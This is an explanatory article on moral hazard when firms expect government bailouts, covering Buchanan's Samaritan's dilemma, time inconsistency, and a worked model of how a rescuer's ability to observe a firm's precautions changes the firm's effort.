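# Moral hazard from expected rescue of firms under asymmetric information

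## What a rescue is and why expecting one changes behaviour

In November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, spoke of a government "backstop" for the company's infrastructure spending and then withdrew the word, Quartz reported in *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*.

A rescue, or bailout, is public money, a guarantee or other help given to a firm that would otherwise fail. The rescuer is usually a government. *Essays on Uncertainty in Public Economics and Cooperative Bargaining* (Baris, 2012) quotes the banking writer Walter Bagehot, who warned in 1873 that helping a bad bank now is the surest way to stop a good one from appearing later. A firm that expects help has less reason to avoid needing it. How much less depends on what the government can observe about the firm and whether it can commit itself in advance.

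### What counts as a rescue

Governments often give money to solar-panel makers and dairy farmers, but few people call these payments bailouts. *A Framework for Bailout Regulation* (Casey and Posner, 2015) attributes the difference mostly to timing. A rescue comes after the loss, and it goes to someone who cannot meet their obligations and had no legal right to the money. Deposit insurance is not a rescue by this definition. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation repays depositors up to $250,000 when an American bank collapses, but banks have paid premiums for this and submitted to rules against excessive risk. Emergency loans from the Federal Reserve to firms that are not banks do count as rescues, because those firms paid nothing in advance and had no claim to the money.

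The timing of a rescue affects incentives as well as how a rescue is defined. Before a loss, an insurer can charge a reckless customer more or refuse to cover them, but a rescuer who steps in after the loss has charged nothing and set no conditions beforehand.

Casey and Posner would not count help to a firm that everybody knows is finished as a rescue; they class it as a subsidy. The label makes little difference to a firm deciding how careful to be. The help doesn't have to be cash. In the American savings-and-loan crisis, regulators persuaded solvent institutions to buy insolvent ones by promising not to enforce certain rules against the buyers. The firm that receives the money may not be the one that gains most. When the government rescued the insurer AIG in 2008, it wiped out most of the shareholders' stake, but AIG's creditors and trading partners also benefited and took no such loss.

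### A safe plan and a risky one

Moral hazard occurs when one party takes less precaution because someone else will bear part of the loss. Precaution means any action that makes failure less likely but takes money, time or work; economists often call it effort and write it *e*. The term "moral hazard" comes from fire insurance, which, as Arrow notes in *The Economics of Agency* (1984), makes people less careful and even gives them a reason to commit arson. Limited liability builds moral hazard into companies, because owners can lose only what they put in. Creditors, and anyone else the company harms, bear the rest of the loss.

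In an invented example, a firm's owners put in nothing and borrow 60 from lenders who want only to break even on average. A safe plan brings in 100 for certain. A risky plan has a 60% chance of bringing in 150 and otherwise brings in nothing, for an average of 90. If the firm fails, its suppliers, staff and customers lose a further 100 between them. That 100 is the external cost of failure, *c*, which is the harm that a firm's failure does to others and that the firm does not bear.

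Suppose no rescue is possible and the lenders can see which plan the owners have chosen. For the safe plan, the lenders ask for 60 back, and the owners keep 40. For the risky plan, the lenders will be repaid only six times in ten, so they ask for 100. The owners then keep 50 when the plan works, or 30 on average, so they prefer the safe plan.

If everyone expects the government to repay the lenders when the firm fails, the lenders stop caring which plan the owners choose and ask for 60 either way. The risky plan is then worth 0.6 × 90 = 54 to the owners, so they switch to it. The table gives average gains and losses, assuming that a rescue keeps the firm running and so prevents the harm to others.

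| Plan | Owners | Lenders | Taxpayers | Suppliers, staff, customers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Risky, no rescue possible | 30 | 0 | 0 | −40 | −10 |
| Risky, rescue expected and given | 54 | 0 | −24 | 0 | 30 |

The rescue is worth 24 to the owners, exactly what it costs taxpayers on average. All of the government's money goes to the lenders, but the owners have already received their benefit through cheap credit. So wiping out the shareholders when the rescue comes, as in the AIG case, does not by itself remove the incentive.

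In other rescues, the firm survives with its owners in place, and the effect is more direct. Help makes the firm more likely to survive whatever it does, so each extra precaution adds less to its chance of survival.

### Why a promise of "no rescue" may not be believed

Given the figures in the table, a government would want the owners to choose the safe plan, but it can't get them to do so by announcing that no rescue will ever come. If the owners take the risky plan anyway and it fails, the government can either pay 60 for a rescue or let suppliers, staff and customers lose 100. Paying is cheaper, and the owners and lenders could work this out at the start, so the announcement doesn't change what they do.

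Economists call this time inconsistency, meaning that the policy that was best to announce is no longer best when it is time to carry it out. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gave the original statement of the problem, with a flood plain as one example. It would be better if nobody built houses there, but once the houses exist, it is worth building dams and levees to protect them. People build there because they expect this protection, and the army engineers then provide it. People would have stayed away if they had been sure that the engineers would not build any dams.

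This problem arises even though Kydland and Prescott assume that everyone agrees on the goal and that policymakers know what their actions will do. When policymakers later decide whether to build the dams, they take the houses as given, so they leave out how expecting the dams affected where people chose to build. Patents raise the same problem. Once an invention exists, it is efficient to let everyone copy it, but if a government always did so, people would soon invent less. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* points out that people have seen policymakers help flood victims before, and so may not believe a promise that this time will be different.

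*Bailouts, Time Inconsistency, and Optimal Regulation* (Chari and Kehoe 2013) applies the argument to firms. In its model, investors cannot see how hard managers work, and managers work partly to avoid a costly bankruptcy in which they would lose their jobs. A government that could commit itself in advance would leave these arrangements alone. Without commitment, it decides whether to rescue distressed firms after managers have chosen how hard to work, when bankruptcy is still costly but can no longer affect their effort. In the one-period version of the model, it taxes the healthy firms and rescues every distressed one. Managers and investors expect this and sign contracts under which managers work too little. Chari and Kehoe (2016), published under the same title in the *American Economic Review*, contrasts this result with the common view that rescues repair failures in private markets.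 In the model, private markets are efficient without rescues, and rescues make them less so.

Commitment is the ability to bind oneself to a rescue policy in advance and keep to it when a firm is failing. Passing a law may not be enough. The US Congress listed "ending bailouts" as one of the purposes of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 in its preamble, but Casey and Posner point out that Congress may disregard its own earlier legislation. They also doubt that it should want to bind itself completely. Crises are hard to foresee in detail, and in their view a rescue that costs $5 billion and prevents $100 billion of losses to society is a good one.

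If *c* were 40 in the example, however, a government that weighed only its own outlay against the harm to others would let the firm fail, so its promise not to rescue it would be believable. In Baris's model, too, rescues happen only when *c* is large enough. He is sceptical that anyone knows when it is, because accurate estimates of *c* are usually missing and, he writes, somebody always claims that the costs of failure are too big to bear once a rescue is being considered.

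### What the rescuer cannot see

So far we have assumed that the government knows everything about the firm. In practice, it may be unable to see what precautions the firm takes, which is hidden conduct. It may also be unable to see how sound or needy the firm is, which is hidden condition. Economists call this condition the firm's type. Knowing a firm's conduct is not enough to determine its condition, because a careful firm can be weak through bad luck and a careless one can be rich.

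Arrow called the two problems hidden action and hidden information. A patient cannot check whether a physician is being as diligent as possible, which is an example of hidden action. Life insurance involves hidden information, because some buyers know they are more likely than others to die young and the company cannot tell them apart. If it charges everyone the same premium, the high-risk buyers take more cover. Arrow adds that actions stay hidden only because luck also affects the outcome. If the outcome depended on effort alone, anyone could work out the effort from it. A government usually cannot tell whether a firm is failing because it was careless or because it had a bad year.

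Many economists use "moral hazard" to mean hidden action and "adverse selection" to mean hidden information, although Arrow thought that both terms, borrowed from insurance, fitted only special cases. But moral hazard as defined above does not require anything to be hidden. In the example, the lenders and the government can see the risky plan, and the owners still choose it.

"Incomplete information" is the more misleading term. Game theorists use it only for not knowing another player's payoffs, meaning what that player wants and how much, and they call not knowing what another player has done "imperfect information". The University of Amsterdam slides *Game Theory 2024* (2024) illustrate incomplete information with haggling, where a buyer does not know the seller's lowest price, and imperfect information with the game Battleship, where neither player knows where the other has put the ships.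 In this usage, hidden conduct is imperfect information and hidden condition is incomplete information. However, Baris puts the case in which the government cannot observe the firm's effort under the heading "incomplete information", and other authors do the same.

The confusion is understandable, because a modeller can treat not knowing a firm's type as not seeing a move. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, explains the method, which John Harsanyi introduced in 1967–68. The modeller adds a fictitious player called Nature, which moves first and picks the firm's type. The firm sees this move, but the government has only a belief about it, such as a 25% chance that the firm is weak.

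### Too much risk compared with what?

A firm takes excessive risk when its precaution falls short of some benchmark, and two benchmarks are in use. Let *p(e)* be the probability of failure, which falls as precaution *e* rises, *v(e)* the cost of precaution to the firm, and *y* the value of survival to the firm.

The own-choice benchmark is the precaution the firm would choose if no rescue were possible. It maximises (1 − *p(e)*)·*y* − *v(e)*, so the firm adds precaution until the last unit costs as much as it saves the firm:

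*v′(e)* = −*p′(e)* · *y*

The total-cost benchmark is the precaution that minimises the cost to everyone, including the people whom a failure would hurt:

*v′(e)* = −*p′(e)* · (*y* + *c*)

If, as is usually assumed, each extra unit of precaution costs more and achieves less than the last, the total-cost benchmark is the higher of the two whenever *c* is above zero. A firm that ignores the harm it does to others therefore takes too little care even when no rescue is possible.

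The benchmarks can give very different results. Suppose the risky plan in the example instead brings in 180 when it works. With no rescue, and with lenders who price the risk, the owners now expect 0.6 × 80 = 48 from the risky plan and 40 from the safe one, so they choose the risky plan. By the own-choice benchmark, this firm therefore takes no excess risk. But after subtracting the average harm to others, 40, the risky plan leaves everyone together with 8, compared with 40 under the safe plan.

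The usual legal remedy is to make the firm pay for the harm it causes. Shavell (2005) explains that this gives the firm the right incentive to take care if it can pay for all of the harm. If its assets are smaller than the harm it might do, it takes too little care, because it can lose no more than those assets. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof. In the example, a court could order the failed firm to pay the 100 but would collect nothing. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, lists the judgment-proof problem separately from charity hazard, in which people take weaker precautions or buy less insurance because they expect public relief after a disaster. Both limit what the firm can lose, and removing one limit leaves the other in place.

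Authors do not always say which benchmark they mean by "efficient". Trout uses the total-cost benchmark, under which care is efficient when the marginal cost of precaution equals its marginal benefit to society. Baris uses the word for the effort a firm makes when it expects no rescue, which the firm chooses without taking *c* into account. When he finds that rescues push effort "below the efficient level", he is measuring only the reduction caused by the rescue, which is smaller than the shortfall from the total-cost benchmark.

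### Equilibrium, signals, pooling and separating

In a Nash equilibrium, as Slantchev explains it, nobody can gain by changing only their own strategy. The risky plan followed by a rescue is an equilibrium in the example because the owners do best with the risky plan if the government will pay, and the government does best to pay once the plan has failed. The safe plan combined with a threat never to pay is also an equilibrium, since the government never has to act on the threat if the owners choose the safe plan. Theorists usually rule out such equilibria by requiring each move to be the best available when it is made, which is another form of the time-inconsistency argument.

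A signal is an action from which others may learn something about the condition of whoever takes it. In Slantchev's example of a superpower crisis, a weak Soviet Union might act tough to win concessions, so the United States cannot assume that toughness reflects strength. The action is informative only to the extent that the weak would lose more than they gained by copying it.

Suppose each firm can repay a large loan early. In a pooling equilibrium, sound and weak firms make the same choice, so either all of them repay early or none do. Watching them therefore doesn't change the government's beliefs about which firms are sound.

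In a separating equilibrium, sound firms repay early and weak ones do not, so the government can identify the sound firms by their early repayment. This requires that repaying early costs a weak firm more than it would gain from being mistaken for a sound one, and costs a sound firm less than it gains from being recognised as sound.

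## The Samaritan's dilemma with complete information

In the simplest model of rescue, the firm and the government each know what the other wants, and the government can see the firm's condition and how careful it has been before deciding whether to help. The firm still takes too little care, because it knows that the government would rather help a careless firm than let it fail.

### Buchanan's argument

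The argument comes from James Buchanan's *The Samaritan's Dilemma*, a 1975 essay that the *Independent Review* reprinted in 2025. The title refers to the parable in Luke's gospel in which a Samaritan helps a traveller whom robbers have left half dead. Unlike the traveller, Buchanan's recipient can affect how much help he needs, because he can choose whether to work.

A helper gives the recipient money in the hope that he will find work, but he takes the money and stays idle. According to an account of the essay in the economics magazine ProMarket, she keeps paying because she would rather support an idle man than watch him go hungry. Refusing would force him to work, as she wants, but only after he had gone hungry. The recipient likes money without work best. He would work only if he expected no money, and he has no reason to expect that.

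Buchanan thought people had become too "soft" to escape this trap, because they weigh only the short-run costs and benefits of each decision. He wanted helpers to show what he called strategic courage by refusing help now, putting up with the distress, and later helping those who had begun to make an effort.

Buchanan distinguished an active from a passive version of the dilemma. Dijkstra (2002), in *Samaritan vs. Rotten Kid*, separates the two by what the helper cares about. A passive Samaritan cares about her own money and the recipient's well-being. An active Samaritan also cares about the work itself, so once she is giving, she wants the recipient to work even though he would rather stay in bed.

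Dijkstra analyzes the passive version with amounts instead of yes-or-no choices. The recipient decides how hard to work, and then the helper decides how much to give. An extra dollar does more for a poor man than for a comfortable one, so she gives more the less he has earned. He foresees this and works less than she would like. If she fixes the gift first, working less no longer gets him a larger gift. He then works the amount that is best for him given the gift, which is also the amount she would have chosen for him.

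### A government and a firm

Baris turns the dilemma into a game in which a firm chooses low or high effort and a government chooses whether to help. Each pair of numbers gives the government's ranking of an outcome, then the firm's, from 3 (best) to 0 (worst).

| | Help | Do not help |
|---|---|---|
| Low effort | 2, 3 | 0, 0 |
| High effort | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |

If the firm has chosen low effort, the government gets 2 by helping and 0 by refusing. If the firm has chosen high effort, the government gets 3 by helping and 1 by refusing. Helping is therefore its dominant strategy. The firm has no dominant strategy, because it prefers low effort if help is coming (3 against 2) and high effort if it isn't (1 against 0). But the firm knows the government's preferences, so it expects help and chooses low effort.

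The outcome with payoffs of 2 for the government and 3 for the firm is the only Nash equilibrium, since in every other cell at least one side would gain by switching. This is the active version of the dilemma by Dijkstra's test, because when the government helps, it wants high effort and the firm wants low effort.

The government gains nothing by moving first. If it commits to refusing help, the firm chooses high effort, but the government gets 1, less than the 2 it gets in the dilemma. A conditional promise would do better. If the government commits to helping only a firm that has made a high effort, the firm gets 2 from high effort and 0 from low effort, so it chooses high effort and the government gets 3. This requires that the government can see the firm's effort and that the firm believes the government would refuse to help a firm that made a low effort.

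Invented amounts can illustrate where the preferences behind the rankings come from. Suppose the external cost of failure, *c*, is 100, help costs the government 10, survival is worth 100 to the firm, and high effort costs the firm 25. Without help, the firm fails 80% of the time with low effort and 50% with high effort. With help, it fails 30% of the time with low effort and 10% with high effort. The government counts the harm to others as its own loss. The table gives average payoffs, again with the government's first.

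| | Help | Do not help |
|---|---|---|
| Low effort | −40, 70 | −80, 20 |
| High effort | −20, 65 | −50, 25 |

In the top left cell, for example, the government pays 10 and faces a 30% chance of losing 100. Both sides rank the four outcomes as they do in Baris's table. High effort is worthwhile for the firm only without help, when it raises the chance of survival by 30 percentage points, a gain worth 30 for an effort that costs 25. With help, the same effort raises the chance by only 20 points, which is worth less than it costs.

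### Changing what the government wants

Baris next supposes that the government announces a different ranking and that the firm believes it. In the new ranking, leaving a careless firm without help comes first and helping one comes last.

| | Help | Do not help |
|---|---|---|
| Low effort | 0, 3 | 3, 0 |
| High effort | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

If the firm chooses low effort, the government will refuse to help and the firm will get 0. If it chooses high effort, the government will help and the firm will get 2, so it chooses high effort. The announcement therefore gives the government its favourite outcome under the original ranking, a careful firm that receives help, and the government never has to refuse anyone.

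This depends on the order of moves, though Baris does not spell that out. If the government has to decide without seeing the firm's effort, no pair of fixed choices is stable, because a firm sure of help would switch to low effort and a government sure of low effort would refuse to help. If the ranks are treated as amounts, the only equilibrium is a random one in which the government helps half of the time and the firm chooses low effort a quarter of the time.

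The announced ranking is also less plausible than it needs to be. Few firms would believe that the outcome a government most prefers is the failure of a careless firm. The government need only prefer refusing a careless firm to helping it, while still preferring to help a careful one. Even this may be hard to believe. Baris imagines managers who expect job losses to hurt the government's popularity, so they ignore the announcement, choose low effort and wait for the money.

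A government could hand the decision to someone whose preferences differ from its own. Dughera and Marciano (2025), in *Post-contractual Anarchy and the Samaritan's Dilemma*, discuss Buchanan's proposal for institutions that would keep helpers from becoming personally involved. An official who applies a rule does not have to watch anyone go hungry. But this distance causes other problems, and *Bureaucratic Altruism in International Transfers* argues that when foreign aid passes through large organisations, it harms recipients in ways beyond the loss of self-reliance.

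### Testing the premises

The argument has four premises:

1. The helper does better by helping than by refusing, even when the recipient has been careless.
2. The recipient does better by being careless if help will come anyway.
3. The helper decides after the recipient has acted and cannot bind herself beforehand.
4. The recipient knows all this.

If all four hold, the recipient is careless and the helper pays. Each of them can fail.

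Whether a government gains by helping a careless firm depends on *c*. In the invented example, 10 of help cuts a careless firm's chance of failure by 50 percentage points, so it is worth giving only if *c* is above 20. The same help cuts a careful firm's chance of failure by 40 points, so it is worth giving only if *c* is above 25. When *c* is below 20, the firm expects no help and takes care. The firm has the weakest incentive to take care when *c* is between 20 and 25, because the government would help it only if it had been careless. If it took care, it would lose the help and also pay for the effort.

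A firm may do better by being careful even when help is certain. If high effort cost the firm 15 instead of 25, it would get 75 by being careful and 70 by being careless. Another exception is the economist Gary Becker's rotten kid theorem. Dijkstra compares it with Buchanan's dilemma because the order of moves is the same but the result is the opposite. A selfish child takes an action that affects both his own income and his parent's, and the parent then decides how much money to give him. If she always evens out their incomes, an act that costs the child 10 and brings the parent 30 leaves each of them 10 better off, so the child does it out of self-interest.

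Becker's result holds because money is the only good in this family and a dollar from the parent is always worth a dollar to the child, so he cannot make her gifts more valuable by behaving badly. Buchanan's recipient can make each dollar of help more valuable to himself by earning less. The firm in the example can likewise increase the effect of a rescue by being careless, since the government's 10 prevents 50 of expected harm if the firm has been careless but only 40 if it has been careful. A government that rescues firms can therefore take little reassurance from the theorem.

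The third premise, that the helper cannot bind herself, matters less for very large failures. If the firm believed a promise never to help, it would be careful, and the government would lose half of *c* on average. In the dilemma, the government loses an average of 10 plus three tenths of *c*. When *c* is 30, the promise is worth making because it lowers the average loss from 19 to 15. When *c* is 100, the promise would raise the average loss from 40 to 50, so the government would not want to bind itself to a flat refusal even if it could.

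The government might still refuse one careless firm to teach others, which Buchanan calls strategic courage. In the example, with *c* at 100, refusing costs the government 80 instead of 40. If later firms took care and received help, each would cost it 20 instead of 40, so two such firms would offset the extra cost of the refusal. Koboldt's *Rational Samaritans, strategic moves, and rule-governed behavior* analyses the difficulties of such moves in single and repeated games.

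The firm may choose low effort even if it is not certain of rescue. If it thinks help will come with probability *h* regardless of its effort, it expects 20 + 50*h* from low effort and 25 + 40*h* from high effort, so it chooses low effort whenever *h* is above one half.

### Is altruism needed?

Readers of Buchanan disagree about what he assumed. Baris and Dijkstra both treat his helper as an altruist, while *Inside Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma* argues that he made no assumption about the helper's motives. It adds altruism to his model and finds that altruism alone does not explain the dilemma. The helper must also dislike helping someone who gives nothing back. The paper also finds that more altruistic helpers are less likely to show strategic courage.

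The ProMarket account also treats the helper's dissatisfaction as essential. Buchanan left out any pleasure the helper might take in giving or in seeing the recipient better off, because a helper with enough of that pleasure would be content to support an idle man and would face no dilemma. Marciano (2014) argues in *Exploitation, Mutual Advantage and The Myth of the Samaritan's Dilemma* that helpers gain from their altruism and so have an interest in encouraging dependence. Marciano (2022) finds in *Sado-masochism in Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma* that at some levels of altruism the outcome is Pareto-efficient, meaning that nobody could do better without someone else doing worse.

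This is right among the four outcomes in Baris's table, since no other cell is better for both sides, but it does not hold with money amounts. Suppose the government in the invented example paid a careful firm 6 on top of the usual help. The firm would get 71 instead of 70, and the government would lose 26 instead of 40. Dijkstra proves more generally that whenever a helper who moves last cannot reach her best outcome, the outcome is not Pareto-efficient.

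The dilemma requires a helper who prefers giving to refusing, but the motive need not be altruism. Baris's government rescues firms because their failure would cost other people their jobs or bring down other firms, and it has no concern for the owners. The government's figures in the invented example likewise leave out the firm's own gains. Buchanan also applied the reasoning to cases without any kindness in them. In one, which ProMarket describes, a property owner would have to spend more on enforcing her rights than thieves take from her, so she lets them go on stealing, and they can count on it.

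The remedy does depend on the helper's motive, though. Dijkstra shows that a helper who moves first can be sure of reaching her best outcome only if the recipient's choice affects nobody else at the margin. The passive Samaritan meets this condition, so she can fix her gift and leave the rest to the recipient. But a firm ignores *c* whatever the size of the rescue, so the condition fails for a government that worries about *c*. Such a government needs a way to act on the firm's precautions directly, as well as a promise about money.

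### Saving too little, and help with a purpose

The recipient can also be careless by saving too little. Lindbeck and Weibull (1988), in *Altruism and Time Consistency*, study two parties who deal with each other over time and care about each other's welfare, such as two relatives or a welfare office and its client. One may free ride on the other's concern, which can leave society as a whole worse off.

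Suppose someone has 100 to last two years and judges a plan by multiplying the two years' spending together, so that even spending is best. Alone, she would spend 50 each year. But a relative will top up her second-year spending to 40 if she has less than that. Saving any amount up to 40 only reduces the gift, so she spends all 100 in the first year and the relative's 40 in the second, for a score of 4,000. If she had spent the same total evenly, 70 each year, her score would have been 4,900 at the same cost to the relative.

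Giving her the 40 at the start does not help, because she would spend 140 in the first year and come back for another 40. A gift of 40 that she cannot touch until the second year works, because she already has the 40 that her relative insists on. Anything she saves now adds to it, so she saves 30.

In 1991, Neil Bruce and Michael Waldman made this case for tying help to a purpose, with welfare programmes in mind. In their example, as summarised in a VoxEU column on the welfare state, people who are entitled to benefits for as long as they are poor have less reason to invest in raising their income. Stephen Coate's 1995 paper on altruism and government transfers made a similar case for insurance. Poor households that receive cash may go uninsured and rely on charity after a loss, so a government can do better by giving them insurance instead. It is uncertain how much this reasoning explains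 why governments provide help in kind. Currie and Gahvari surveyed such programmes and think they exist mostly because of paternalism and because taxpayers care about what recipients consume, though other arguments may fit particular cases.

Baris doubts that either remedy suits firms. A promise not to rescue needs strong assumptions about credibility or strict enforcement, and he considers help in kind impractical for a public bailout. He gives little argument for the second point, but the example of the saver suggests a reason. She cannot make her second year more expensive, so 40 set aside for it is enough. A firm given capital that it cannot pay out to shareholders can still take bigger risks with it and need rescuing again. Restricting the use of the money therefore protects a government only if the government can also see and limit those risks.

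## How much risk a firm takes when its precautions are seen and when they are not

If a government cannot commit to a rescue policy in advance, watching firms more closely can make them less careful. A firm that has visibly neglected its precautions can count on a larger rescue, so a firm may take less care when the government sees its precautions than when it does not.

This follows from a model in which Baris replaces the yes-or-no choices of the Samaritan's dilemma with amounts.

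### The order of moves

1. The firm chooses how much effort, *e*, to put into precautions, at a cost of *v(e)*.
2. A shock such as a financial crisis arrives with probability π. If no shock arrives, the firm survives and receives *y*.
3. If the shock arrives, the rescuer chooses a payment, *b*, which may be zero.
4. The firm then fails with probability *p(e, b)*. If it fails, it receives nothing and other people lose *c*. If it survives, it receives *y*.

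The firm chooses *e* to maximise its expected payoff:

*y* − π · *p(e, b)* · *y* − *v(e)*

The rescuer chooses *b* to minimise its expected cost, which counts the harm to others as its own loss:

π · [*b* + *p(e, b)* · *c*]

The payment helps the firm only by making failure less likely, and it is not counted in the firm's income. It is as if the government paid the firm's bills through the crisis and the owners could take nothing out.

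Baris assumes that each extra unit of effort costs the firm more than the last, and that the firm's effort (*e*) and the rescuer's money (*b*) both reduce the chance of failure (*p*), with diminishing returns. Most of what follows depends on a further assumption, that money reduces the chance of failure by less when the firm has made more effort (∂²*p*/∂*e*∂*b* > 0). This also means that effort reduces it by less when the rescuer pays more.

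### Why the careless firm gets more money

Suppose the rescuer can see *e*. By the time it chooses a payment, the shock has arrived and the firm can no longer change its precautions. The rescuer therefore adds money until the last unit prevents exactly one unit of expected harm:

−(∂*p*/∂*b*) · *c* = 1

If the firm had been more careful, that last unit of money would have prevented less harm, so the rescuer would not have spent it. Differentiating the condition gives the size of the response:

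*b′(e)* = −(∂²*p*/∂*e*∂*b*) / (∂²*p*/∂*b*²)

Both second derivatives are positive, so *b′(e)* is negative. The rescuer therefore pays more to a firm that took less care, just as Dijkstra's helper gives more to a recipient who has earned less.

### Two reasons to take less care

A firm that knows the rescuer can see its effort takes this response into account. It adds effort until

*v′(e)* = π · *y* · [−∂*p*/∂*e* − (∂*p*/∂*b*) · *b′(e)*]

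The left side is the cost of a little more effort. On the right, the first term in the brackets is the direct gain in safety. The second term is subtracted because more effort leads to a smaller payment, which offsets part of that gain.

If the rescuer cannot see effort, it has to settle on a payment without knowing what the firm has actually done. The firm cannot change that payment by being more or less careful, so the deduction disappears:

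*v′(e)* = π · *y* · [−∂*p*/∂*e*]

The firm still takes less care than it would without a rescue, because the expected payment makes each precaution less useful (the insurance effect). The deduction in the first condition reduces care further (the strategic effect), but only when the rescuer can see the firm's effort.

Baris proves that care falls below its no-rescue level whether or not the rescuer can see it, but he does not compare the two cases. His model implies that a firm the rescuer will help always takes less care when its care is visible. Suppose a firm has chosen its effort while nobody could see it, and that effort now becomes visible. Taking more care cannot benefit the firm, because its effort was already the best choice for the payment it expected, and more care would now reduce that payment. Taking slightly less care does benefit it, because the effort it saves is worth about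 as much as the safety it loses directly, and the rescuer also pays it more.

The direction of both effects depends on Baris's assumption that money and care are substitutes. In *Bailouts and Systemic Insurance*, Dell'Ariccia and Ratnovski (2014) consider banks that can fail because other banks do. Suppose care raises the probability that a bank's own loans hold up from 50% to 80%, but other banks' failures have a 40% chance of making the bank fail anyway. Care then adds only 18 percentage points to its chance of survival. If the government protects it from other banks' failures, care adds the full 30 points.

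Help of this kind makes care more useful, so the cross-derivative in Baris's notation changes sign. The rescuer would then pay more to a careful firm, and both effects would encourage care. Dell'Ariccia and Ratnovski find that the ordinary moral hazard remains, and that the protective effect outweighs it only when the risk of contagion is high and the bank gains little else from being rescued.

### A worked example

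Suppose the shock is certain, survival is worth 100 to the firm, failure costs other people 64, and each unit of effort costs the firm 1. Let the probability of failure be

*p* = 1 / [(1 + *e*)(1 + *b*)]

A firm that makes no effort and gets no help is sure to fail, and the first unit of either effort or money halves the risk. (A constant cost of effort is simpler than the rising cost Baris assumes, and it does not affect the argument, since effort still has diminishing returns.)

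If no rescue is possible, the firm minimises *e* + 100/(1 + *e*), so it chooses an effort of 9 and fails 10% of the time.

If a rescue is possible, the rescuer's best payment *b* to a firm with effort *e* satisfies 1 + *b* = 8/√(1 + *e*). The rescuer would pay 7 to a firm that had made no effort, 3 to a firm with an effort of 3, and 1 to a firm with an effort of 15.

When effort is unseen, the firm takes the payment as given, and its best effort satisfies 1 + *e* = 10/√(1 + *b*). This condition and the one for the rescuer's payment both hold only when effort is about 4.4 and the payment is about 2.4. The rescuer can do this calculation, so it correctly expects an effort of about 4.4, but it cannot react if the firm chooses a different effort.

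When effort is visible, the firm knows how much the rescuer will pay at each level of effort. Substituting that payment into *p* gives a failure probability of 1/[8√(1 + *e*)]. The firm must therefore quadruple 1 + *e* to halve its risk of failure, whereas with a fixed payment it would only have to double 1 + *e*. The firm chooses an effort of about 2.4, and the rescuer pays about 3.3.

The table also includes the case where the rescuer can commit to helping only a careful firm, and the combination of effort and payment that minimises the total cost. Both are discussed below. The rescuer's cost is the payment plus the expected harm to others. The total cost is the rescuer's cost plus the firm's effort and expected loss.

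| | Effort | Payment | Chance of failure | Rescuer's cost | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rescue possible | 9.0 | 0 | 10.0% | 6.4 | 25.4 |
| Rescue, effort unseen | 4.4 | 2.4 | 5.4% | 5.9 | 15.7 |
| Rescue, effort seen | 2.4 | 3.3 | 6.8% | 7.7 | 16.9 |
| Effort seen, binding threshold | 16.2 | 1.1 | 2.8% | 2.9 | 21.9 |
| Lowest total cost | 4.5 | 4.5 | 3.3% | 6.6 | 14.4 |

When effort is visible, the rescuer's cost rises from 5.9 to 7.7, while the firm's own cost, including effort, falls slightly, from 9.8 to 9.2. A firm in this position would therefore willingly let the government inspect its precautions.

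The strategic effect accounts for only part of the fall in effort from 4.4 to 2.4, because the payment also rises, and a larger payment strengthens the insurance effect. If the rescuer had promised to pay 3.3 whatever the firm did, the firm would have chosen an effort of 3.8. So the insurance effect of that payment lowers effort from 9 to 3.8, and the strategic effect lowers it further to 2.4.

At an effort of 2.4, a little more effort would reduce the firm's expected loss by 2 for each unit spent if the rescuer's payment stayed the same. But the rescuer would cut its payment by 0.64 for each unit of effort, which would make the firm less safe and raise its expected loss by 1. The net reduction of 1 only just covers the cost of the effort.

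### Less care, but fewer failures

In the example, the prospect of a rescue makes the firm less careful but also less likely to fail. Even when effort is visible, the chance of failure falls from 10% to 6.8%, because the rescuer's money more than makes up for the reduced precautions. Someone who looked only at failure rates would therefore miss the moral hazard.

The effect of expected rescue on a firm's risk depends on *c*, the harm its failure would do. If *c* were 9 and the rescuer couldn't see effort, a firm that chose an effort of 9 would be too safe to be worth rescuing, so it would get no rescue and take no less care. If the rescuer could see effort, the firm would cut its effort to 5.5 to get a payment of less than 0.2, and its chance of failure would rise to 13%. The firm gains because the effort it saves is worth more to it than the safety it loses. With visible effort, the prospect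 of rescue makes failure more likely when *c* is between about 8.4 and 20, and less likely when *c* is above 20. With unseen effort, any rescue in this example makes failure less likely.

According to Baris, a policy of rescuing firms is worth having when the payment is less than *c* times the reduction in the chance of failure, compared with a firm that expects no help. In the example, the policy is worth having when effort is unseen, since a payment of 2.4 avoids harm worth 3.0, but not when effort is seen, since the rescuer then pays 3.3 to avoid harm worth 2.1. A rescuer that could see effort would do better to promise never to help, unless *c* were above about 128.

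A rescuer's promise not to help the firm is hard to believe because of time inconsistency. Once the firm has chosen an effort of 2.4, helping costs the rescuer 7.7 and refusing costs 18.9.

### Why the no-rescue level is not efficient

In the example, the no-rescue effort that Baris calls "efficient" does not minimize total cost. A failure costs the firm 100 and others 64. Spending about 4.5 each on effort and the rescue gives the lowest total cost, 14.4. Without a rescue, effort is twice as high and the total cost is 25.4. Relying on effort alone is wasteful because effort and rescue money are equally effective and each has diminishing returns.

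The firm's choice of 9 is too high if a rescue is available, but too low if nobody can spend anything on a rescue, since the effort that minimises the total cost is then 11.8. The earlier finding that a firm which ignores the harm it does to others takes too little care even without a rescue applies to the second case, because that comparison left out rescue money.

Rescued firms do not necessarily take enough care. When the rescuer cannot see effort, the firm chooses 4.4, very close to the best level of 4.5, but only because the payment is too small. Given that payment of 2.4, the effort that minimises the total cost is 5.9. When the rescuer sees effort, it pays 3.3, and the effort that minimises the total cost is then 5.1, more than twice what the firm chooses in that case.

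These figures count a unit of public money and a unit of the firm's effort as equal losses to society. If raising taxes did further damage, the best combination would include more effort and a smaller rescue. But 9 would be the right amount only if a unit of effort counted for much less than a unit of public money.

### When the rescuer sees imperfectly

Governments see some of a firm's precautions, but rarely all of them. A nearly perfect view can produce a very different result from a perfect one. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that when one player moves first and another observes the move, even slight noise in the observation can remove the whole advantage of moving first.

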